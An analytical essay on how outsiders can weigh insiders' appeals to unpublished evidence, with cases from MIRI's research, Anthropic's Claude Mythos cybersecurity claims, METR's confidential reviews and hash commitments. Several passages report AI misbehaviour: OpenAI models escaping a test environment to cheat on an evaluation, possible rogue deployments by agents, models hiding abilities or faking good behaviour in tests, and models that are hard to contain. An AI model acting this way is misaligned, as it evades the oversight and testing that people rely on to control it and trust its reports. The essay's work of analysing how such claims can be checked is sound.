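A project can be reasonable to try even if it fails. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), MIRI described its approach as trying things that no one else is trying, with "lots of stuff that doesn't pan out and the occasional home run". A group that works this way should expect to fail often. The failure counts more against the forecast than against the decision to try. Soares had predicted his reviewers fairly well in 2016, but in 2019 he was wrong about his own research. An appeal to unpublished work depends mostly on the researcher's judgement of their own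 research.

MIRI kept publishing other work during these years, including a 2019 paper on the risk that a trained AI system will develop goals of its own. MIRI was extremely happy with the research and discussion this paper prompted. The private programme did not go well, though a reader who admired such papers might reasonably have expected it to. MIRI had warned readers that its public work was not representative of the whole.

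### Whether an outsider could have told them apart

MIRI was confident about both logical induction and the 2017 programme, so its confidence could not have told an outsider which would succeed. He could have noticed other differences at the time:

1. In 2016 MIRI said it had a particular result. In 2019 Soares reported a growing sense of clarity, which a researcher can have while heading towards a dead end.
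2. Two public papers led up to logical induction, so anyone could see what problem it was supposed to solve. The 2017 programme had published aims but no published steps towards them.
3. Dewey and Christiano saw Result 5 before publication. The charity reviewer who looked at MIRI in December 2018 had heard of no similar arrangement for the newer work.
4. MIRI kept Result 5 confidential while it was preparing the paper. It set no date for releasing the research that began in 2017.

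An outsider who looked for these signs would rightly have trusted the claim about Result 5 more. But these are mostly signs that work is finished. A completed theorem is past the stage at which most research fails, and the 2017 programme was still in that stage. MIRI's research on logical uncertainty might have looked just as unpromising by these tests a year or two before Garrabrant found his algorithm. So an outsider in 2018 could tell that he had little reason to believe in the new programme, but not that it would fail.

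He could have learned something by waiting. Suppose that in 2017 he gave the programme a 50 percent chance of eventual success, and thought that a programme on course to succeed had a 40 percent chance each year of producing something MIRI would announce. After two years without an announcement, he should have lowered the chance of success to about 26 percent. But if MIRI's secrecy reduced the yearly chance of an announcement to 10 percent, he should have lowered it only to about 45 percent. Outsiders therefore take much longer to find out that a project is going badly under a policy of nondisclosure, and donors may keep funding it in the meantime.

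### Private reasons for short timelines

Between about 2017 and 2019, some people in and around MIRI came to think that AGI might arrive soon, and many of them advised against discussing their reasons. Some of this urgency was expressed publicly, as in Ray Arnold's post *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, from around 2017, which presented the views of Andrew Critch, a co-author of the logical induction paper. The post urged readers to make their timelines shorter and more explicit than they had been two years earlier. A colleague of Arnold's later remarked that many of Arnold's beliefs on the subject came from trusting someone more directly involved.

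In 2019 Riceissa, a LessWrong user, asked about claims that leaders of MIRI and a related organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, were highly confident that AGI was very near. One commenter compared the situation to a herd running from a jaguar, where most of the animals run because the others are running. The commenter said this is often sensible, but that those at the front would not explain why they thought a jaguar was coming when people asked them.

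The same commenter had heard a rumour that a conference talk by Dario Amodei had frightened everyone, including MIRI. Someone else replied that the idea of MIRI deferring to Amodei on timelines was "not even remotely reasonable". So even people close to these organisations did not know where the belief had come from.

MIRI's public statements were milder than the rumours. A commenter quoted one in which MIRI said that its researchers had no consensus, and that their combined estimate put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not arriving by 2035. Riceissa had already seen such statements and asked the question because they did not match what people were saying in private.

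Later accounts give some idea of the private reasons. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that Soares had told her the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. He gave no details, saying they would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out for herself, which she thought was ridiculous to expect of her.

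Soares disputed Taylor's interpretation. According to a correction that Taylor added, he said he had not meant that the pieces were probably available, and had not believed that either of them was likely to come up with a workable design. He had also replied to her earlier account of her time at MIRI, writing that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt "misunderstood and/or misconstrued" on some specific points. He recalled that the two of them regularly miscommunicated. If Soares is right, Taylor mistook a speculative suggestion for a claim to have secret knowledge, which can easily happen when nobody writes the claim down.

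Two other recollections suggest that outsiders overestimated how much reasoning was hidden. Someone who had spoken to Soares about a month before Riceissa asked the question reported that Soares gave the same arguments as an essay Yudkowsky had published in October 2017. Another person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was worth getting into without also concluding that it was dangerous. They were mainly hiding their opinion, and they would have had the same reason to hide it with or without a good argument.

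Taylor also pointed out that people can demonstrate secret knowledge without revealing it. For example, mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries won public contests using methods they kept secret. By her account, nobody at MIRI used secret knowledge about AGI to win bets or persuade people who disagreed.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

As of December 2026, AI systems do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, including software engineering and original mathematics. In 2019, Taylor attacked the claim that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. That claim still has more than a decade to come true and looks far more plausible than she thought. MIRI's published estimate now seems too cautious, and in this respect the private worry was closer to the truth. An outsider who ignored the worry because the reasons for it were secret would have been worse prepared for what happened.

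The more extreme forecasts have not yet come true. An anonymous post that a commenter linked in 2019 accused MIRI's leaders of predicting that the world would be destroyed within a decade. That decade has a few years left at most. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030.

If a claim backed by a hidden argument turns out to be true, outsiders should think better of the argument, but perhaps only a little. In the example of the 1,000 disputes, the claim was true for 144 of the 180 good arguments that insiders appealed to and for 192 of the 480 bad ones. Learning that the claim was true raises the probability that the hidden argument was good from 0.27 to 0.43, so the argument is still more likely to be bad.

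A reader could also have arrived at short timelines from public sources, without the unpublished work. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had publicly put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. Yudkowsky had written publicly about what he learned from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The herd comparison describes how others could have arrived at short timelines with no argument at all.

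Taylor took MIRI's 2020 announcement as support for a narrower point, that Soares had never known a workable design for AGI. That is probably true, and Soares did not say he had. But the announcement is poor evidence for it, because it was about a failure to find new foundations for alignable AI, and someone might know how to build AGI without knowing how to make it safe.

Nobody has published technical reasons from 2017 that outsiders could compare with how AI has since developed. An outsider would need a document from that time setting out what the insiders expected and why before crediting them for their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

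### Three cases from one organisation

MIRI's work on logical induction was good before it was published, so unpublished work is not always worthless. But capable people at MIRI also sincerely believed in the unpublished work of the 2017 programme for three years and then abandoned it, so researchers' sincerity and ability are not enough to justify trusting their unpublished work.

The record gives very little evidence of how often MIRI's unpublished work turns out well. Suppose an outsider starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then counts logical induction as a success and the 2017 programme as a failure. He can then be 95 percent sure that the rate lies between about 9 and 91 percent, compared with 2.5 and 97.5 percent before he counted either case. He cannot count the timelines case, because he knows something about the conclusion but almost nothing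 about the reasons. Soares was also closely involved in all three cases, so they partly test his judgement and would be a poor guide to another organisation.

The cases that outsiders can judge may also be unusual. They know about logical induction because MIRI published it, and about the 2017 programme because MIRI announced that it had failed. The public record will make MIRI's hidden work look worse than it is if MIRI has discovered something important and dangerous, which it would presumably keep secret, and better than it is if MIRI has quietly dropped other projects. The unpublished item from 2010 that the charity reviewer thought MIRI might have forgotten could be either a dangerous discovery or a dropped project.

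## How the laboratories' unpublished results have fared

Unlike MIRI, the frontier laboratories sell products. Much of what they know about a new model is private at first, but outsiders can test the model once it is on sale, and sometimes earlier. Outsiders therefore have a fairly good record of how the laboratories' claims about their models' abilities have turned out, but much less evidence for judging claims about whether the models pursue the goals their makers intended.

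The best evidence of how unpublished results fare in alignment disputes would be a case in which an academic published an objection, a laboratory employee answered that an internal result showed otherwise, and the laboratory later released the result. Public disputes that reached the last step are hard to find. Laboratory staff may still make such appeals often, in conversation or on social media, where they leave little trace.

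Outsiders do hear general warnings. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. He has presumably seen tests that outsiders have not. But he was endorsing an essay by Dario Amodei, not answering a critic, and he named no experiment that anyone could look up later. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that earlier hints rested mostly on speculation that everyone shared, and an outsider cannot tell whether this warning rests on more than that.

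The laboratory appeals that outsiders can judge are therefore mostly about capabilities.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce disinformation and spam. Some academics objected that withholding the full model kept other researchers from reproducing the work. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping its model and spreading fear.

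OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November 2019, when it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published a model of the same size.

After the release, anyone could run GPT-2 and see how well it wrote, which settled any dispute about its abilities. The claim about danger is harder to judge. OpenAI probably overestimated how soon people would misuse such a model, but the delay also gave others nine months to prepare, and nobody can say what would have happened without it.

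Critics recalled this episode seven years later, when Anthropic withheld a model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a deeplearning.ai article, compared the two decisions. It said that Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt".

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, through Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations access to it so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

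Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws secret but published a long technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which described some flaws in full. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The post also compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to attack) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

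In another test, the models searched for crashes in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded each crash from 1, the mildest, to 5, which meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 produced one crash at level 3 and none higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

These results were Anthropic's own, but they were specific. Most of the attention went to Anthropic's much broader claim that it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity.

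### The 198 reviews

The evidence for the severity of those flaws was a set of 198 reports that security contractors had checked by hand. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if that held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, though they said they could not be certain of this.

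Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to the small number of reviews, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. If the 198 reports had been a random sample, the true rate of agreement would very probably lie between about 84 and 93 percent, which is precise enough for a claim about "thousands".

Anthropic sent contractors the flaws it considered most severe, not a random sample. A model may well be more reliable about its most striking findings than about the rest, so agreement on the most severe flaws is weak evidence about the others.

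Tom's Hardware also made mistakes. It wrote that Mythos had been unable to exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But Anthropic's post describes in detail how Mythos turned known kernel flaws into programs that give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a better objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not tell how often Mythos raised a false alarm. Independent researchers had found that similar models that caught nearly every real flaw also reported convincing but imaginary ones in correct code, so skilled people still have to sort through the output of such models.

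Anthropic had a partial answer, because most of the flaws in its post involved programs misusing the computer's memory, which an automatic tool can confirm. But the tool detects only the error, and a person still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it.

### Claims that held

The claim that Mythos was far better at attacking computer systems than earlier models has held up well. The best evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of the model and so did not depend on Anthropic's count of flaws.

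The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. For the second kind of test, the institute had built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

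The AI Security Institute cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment.

The claim that Mythos finds real flaws in important software has also held up. By November 2026 the public record included flaws credited to Anthropic in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, is one of Anthropic's most persistent critics. He began keeping his own list in April to find out whether Anthropic was exaggerating. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts his count at 442 catalogued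 flaws, and he accepts that AI is an effective way of finding them.

Someone who followed Newport's rule in April would have almost entirely discounted Anthropic's announcement until somebody verified it. They would have been wrong about the main point, but the institute's evaluation, published within weeks, would have corrected them.

### Claims that shrank

Mythos's lead over its competitors was smaller, or at least shorter, than the announcement led many people to think. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company-network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both models had substantially exceeded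 the institute's estimate of how fast such abilities were growing. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that private information gives a laboratory a lead of a few months at most.

Others also found some of the same flaws first. VulnCheck noticed in June that several patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports, and that the security company Aisle had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

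Some critics claimed more than the evidence supported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true". In the same post he complained that Anthropic refused to release details and was asking people to trust it. A reader pointed out that without those details Schneier could not know the belief was false. The institute's April results are some evidence against Schneier's claim, though they measured attacks on a network, not the search for new flaws in code.

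Maintainers have also judged the flaws less severe than Claude did. Patrick Cornelißen, who runs a German technology site, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's. His *Glasswing* (2026) mentions an analysis that VulnCheck had cited, in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The gap is much larger than the contractors' 89 percent agreement in April suggested. Maintainers may have an interest in playing down flaws in their own software, but they also know best how people use it.

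Curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, shows how the gap can arise. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Mythos had presented five findings as confirmed, but after hours of checking, the curl team accepted only one, a low-severity vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later community effort that found 18 more, four of them of medium severity. One of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years and was therefore present when Mythos examined it.

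In November, curl received 45 more reports from a free scanning service that Anthropic had set up for open-source projects. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses. It had rated 44 of the findings as low severity and one as medium, so this time it was not claiming to have found anything dramatic. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
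|---|---|
| A security vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report in the last row recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem in the code. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. He added that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

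Schneier and Lie had worried about imaginary flaws, but at least for curl, Claude's usual mistake was to exaggerate real ones.

### What the fixes count for

By November the dispute was over how many flaws had been reported and fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported Garrity's analysis of the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its findings. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment before publication.

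Anthropic's own dashboard gives a different number of fixes. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, whether or not they had replied to the report. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the part of these that the ledger marks as "fixed", so Garrity's count makes the project look worse than it should. The dashboard's totals have grown since May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted an early version:

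| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The dashboard's top number, 37,966 findings, is far higher than even the larger figure because it includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). It also covers several Claude models and goes back to November 2025, so it is not a count of flaws that Mythos has been shown to find.

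The number of fixes depends on maintainers' time as well as the quality of the reports. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a real flaw can wait months for a patch. Anthropic is short of people too. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers with more checking.

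Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of its findings were "true positives", since the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The rate is compatible with those counts. According to Anthropic, it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed. It also counts as true positives real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

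### Claims that remain open

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of the flaws are severe. If the maintainers' figure of 51.3 percent held for all 6,009 findings that the outside firms confirmed, about 3,100 would be high or critical, which would support the claim of "thousands." But the findings that maintainers rated may not be representative, some of the confirmed findings are duplicates, and the total includes seven months of work after the announcement.

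The false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie asked about is also still unknown. The outside firms had reviewed about 17 percent of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritized those that looked most serious. The 94.2 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the other 83 percent.

The hardest claim to judge is that Mythos was too dangerous to release. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of its 442 catalogued flaws, and offered this as a reason to doubt the danger. But Anthropic withheld the model and reported the flaws privately to keep attackers from using them. One would expect few attacks if the flaws were mostly harmless or if the precautions worked, so the figure hardly helps to decide between the two. Cornelißen notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Mythos to fix their own software without telling anyone, so public counts miss some of the benefit.

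An outsider in April could have guessed fairly well which claims would hold up. Anthropic had demonstrated that Mythos could find and exploit flaws, giving named examples and comparisons with earlier models, and the Security Institute soon confirmed that the model was highly capable of carrying out attacks. But Anthropic had estimated the number of severe flaws by extrapolating from findings that people had checked to findings that nobody had checked. Readers can therefore judge a laboratory's appeal to hidden results partly by how much of the claim rests on cases someone has examined.

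### The models nobody outside has seen

In November 2026 Mills reported in Axios on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with them. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

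An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it pointed to a recent case in which it delayed training for security reasons. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied the employees' account or gave details of a test.

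One reason to take the employees seriously is that they were not advertising a product. Another is that some told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, which is awkward to say about one's employer. An outsider who knows only that they are sincere should still ask Goldman's question of how many formed their own opinion. A source can be familiar with a debate without having run the tests or read the results. If a few researchers saw the evidence and the rest trusted them, two dozen sources add much less than two dozen independent opinions would.

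The companies' unreleased models had also produced major mathematical results that autumn. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Outsiders had no access to these models or to the ones the employees feared, which may in some cases have been the same models, but they could check the proofs without it.

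### Why capability claims get settled sooner

A laboratory can publish a proof while keeping the model that wrote it secret. It can also report a software flaw this way, because a maintainer who receives a program that triggers the flaw can run it without knowing anything about Mythos. Claims about alignment are harder to check without the model, because alignment is a property of the model itself. A transcript of a model behaving well or badly is evidence about its alignment, but a reader also needs to know how the laboratory set up the test, how many other transcripts there were, and whether the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

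One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, but no number of tests can show that it never will, because tests cannot cover every situation in which people might use it. If a model misbehaved 0.3 percent of the time, a laboratory that ran 1,000 tests would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A clean result on 1,000 tests therefore rules out rates much above 0.3 percent with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. At 0.3 percent, a model would misbehave in about 3,000 of every million tasks. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often the point in dispute.

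The difficulty also applies to claims that a model lacks a capability. When Mythos failed the industrial simulation in April, the Security Institute warned against concluding that it was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on an ordinary part of the network. A newer version succeeded a month later. A claim that a model has misbehaved can likewise be settled quickly if the laboratory shows what happened. The employees' warnings are claims of this kind, so they are in principle easier to confirm than a company's assurance that its model is safe.

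A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. It might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, but it cannot fake a correct proof. Good behaviour is easier to fake, and one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. If so, good results in tests of behaviour will become weaker evidence as models improve, though correct proofs will not.

Some people also have their own reasons to check capability claims. Curl's developers examined Anthropic's reports because they are responsible for curl, and Garrity counted fixes because his company sells that kind of information. Few people outside a laboratory can check a result about alignment. They would need the model, and usually the version the laboratory tested, since further training before release can change its behavior.

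The Mythos dispute mixed these problems. Confirming whether a given flaw existed was nearly as easy as confirming whether a proof was correct. Assessing its severity took judgement, and maintainers and contractors seem to have judged differently. Whether the model was too dangerous to release depended on what people would have done with it, and seven months later nobody knew. Most claims about alignment are closer to this last question, because they are about how a model would behave in circumstances that have not arisen.

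Claims about the unreleased models are also harder to test. If the employees are right, the companies have good reason not to release the models, so outsiders will not get the usual chance to check the claims by using them. OpenAI ended the argument over what GPT-2 could do by publishing the model. A laboratory that believes its model is uncontrollable cannot responsibly do that, so it would have to show outsiders that it is right in some other way.

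## Ways to check a claim without publishing it

Insiders can let outsiders test a claim while keeping the material behind it secret, so outsiders do not have to either take an insider's word or ignore it. There are several ways to do this, some of them centuries old. They differ in how much an outsider can learn about whether the hidden material exists, whether it is any good, and whether it bears on the claim in dispute.

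### Showing what a secret can do

In 1535 two Italian mathematicians, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, set each other 30 problems. All of Fior's required solving a type of cubic equation, such as x³ + 6x = 20, for which he had a secret formula from his teacher. Tartaglia, who had recently found his own method, solved all 30 and kept the method secret. Anyone could check his answers without knowing the method. For example, x = 2 solves the equation above because 8 + 12 = 20. Jessica Taylor had contests like this in mind when she criticised MIRI's secrecy.

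Tartaglia's performance in 1535 was convincing because a rival chose the problems and because checking an answer was much easier than finding one. Someone who picks his own problems may pick the few he can solve, so the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos deserved more weight than Anthropic's own examples. Tartaglia's spectators still did not learn why his method worked or which other equations it could solve.

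A laboratory can show in the same way that a model can misbehave, and OpenAI did so by accident in July 2026. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. After that, outsiders did not need an employee's word that such models could escape. Nobody can demonstrate that a model will never do this.

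### Public work of the same kind

If a secret is too dangerous to reveal, its holder can demonstrate something similar in public. Anthropic said that its model Mythos had written sophisticated exploits for flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, but the company could not describe those exploits. So Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. Mythos picked out 40 that looked exploitable and, for each one, tried to write a program that would use the flaw to take control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded, and their post explains two of them in detail.

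The public exploits were probably easier to write than the secret ones. Mythos might have read about the flaws during training, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting them. The two exploits in the post also need a permission that well-protected machines do not give to ordinary users. Anthropic said it was reporting others of similar complexity that had neither weakness, but readers could not check this. Anthropic also chose the two examples it thought showed the model at its best. So the post is good evidence that Mythos can write complex exploits, but weaker evidence that the secret ones are as good as Anthropic said.

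Public work can support a claim about hidden work only if the two are similar in the respect that the critic doubts. MIRI's published theorems showed that its researchers could do mathematics, which few critics denied. Critics doubted that MIRI had chosen the right problems, and more theorems of the same kind could not resolve that doubt.

### Confidential referees

Dewey and Christiano acted as confidential referees when MIRI showed them logical induction in 2016. The best-documented recent examples of confidential review come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. METR reviews risk reports, in which AI companies argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company may remove passages from the public version and let METR read the full one.

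For a pilot review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on something readers could not see.

A referee can also tell readers roughly what is missing. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it examined all five redactions. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property. METR thought these labels appropriate, though it noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic said the fifth was for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. METR also considered whether any of the missing passages mattered to its disagreements with Anthropic.

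The review METR (2026) published in May was more critical. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed but did not think Anthropic had shown it. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

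An outsider who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have rated Anthropic's argument more highly than METR did. A referee's reasons can therefore be more informative than the verdict. Readers also need to know what the referee did not examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so its silence on the question does not imply approval.

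### Who chooses and pays the referee

Anthropic decides which evaluators get access. It wants them to have expertise in testing frontier models and to be independent, which rules out owning equity in the company they evaluate. METR does not depend on fees from Anthropic. It took no payment for its largest assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

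METR depends on the laboratories for access, which they can withdraw. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

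METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was unwelcome news for several companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing.

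On the narrower question of automated research, however, METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. A reader of the 2025 pilot thought the process could give a reasonably accurate picture if companies did not brazenly lie, but that nobody knew how well it would work once the risk was large and the pressure greater. The reader worried most that a company might pick a biased reviewer.

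The terms of publication matter as much as the money. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of another part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews less informative even if nobody uses it, because readers can't tell whether the company has blocked other reviews it didn't like.

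A right to redact does less damage if the referee can describe what was removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from the published version, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also said OpenAI's review of the text was reasonable because the evaluation was not meant as robust formal oversight.

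### Hash commitments

A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into a code of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the code begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to an unknown text, or to find two texts with the same code.

Suppose a researcher thinks she knows how a future model will fail, but considers the explanation dangerous. She can commit herself to it as follows:

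1. She writes the explanation down and adds a long string of random characters.
2. She computes the hash of the whole text and publishes the code today.
3. Three years later, when the danger has passed, she publishes the text, including the random characters.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, she had exactly that text three years ago.

The random characters stop people from guessing her text. If the text were just "yes" or "no", a critic could compute the hash of each and see which one matched.

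Scientists did something similar long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of how springs stretch. This established that he had known it first.

A hash commitment proves that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is true. The researcher could also publish hashes of ten forecasts that contradict one another, then reveal only the one that came true. An outsider should therefore ask her how many hashes she has published, and give her little credit unless she promises to reveal the text behind every one.

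Anthropic published hashes for some of its undisclosed Mythos findings. Carlini and colleagues admitted that secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, so they included 15 hashes in the post to hold themselves accountable. The hashed documents were reports of flaws and working exploits, covering web browsers, cryptography libraries, the Linux kernel and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document once the maintainers had dealt with the flaw, and no later than 135 days after reporting it to them. The post's last dated edit, two days after publication, changed only the list of authors, so all 15 documents were still secret then. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has since kept its promise by looking for links where the hashes were.

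Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the codes do not prove anything about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Even when Anthropic reveals a file that describes a serious flaw, the code will show only that Anthropic had the file in April 2026, not that Mythos found the flaw without human help, which was the more surprising claim. The 15 documents also cover only a small part of the thousands of severe flaws that Anthropic said it had found.

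Hashes would have been more useful in the dispute over MIRI's private reasons for expecting AGI soon. If the people who held those reasons had written them down in 2017 and published a hash of the text, they could now reveal the text and let others judge whether their reasoning deserved credit. Publishing the hash would have taken an afternoon and kept the reasons private.

### Machine-checked proof

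A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, but some proofs are too long for people to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on very large computer calculations. After several years, the journal's referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof in a formal language, and in 2014 software finished confirming every step.

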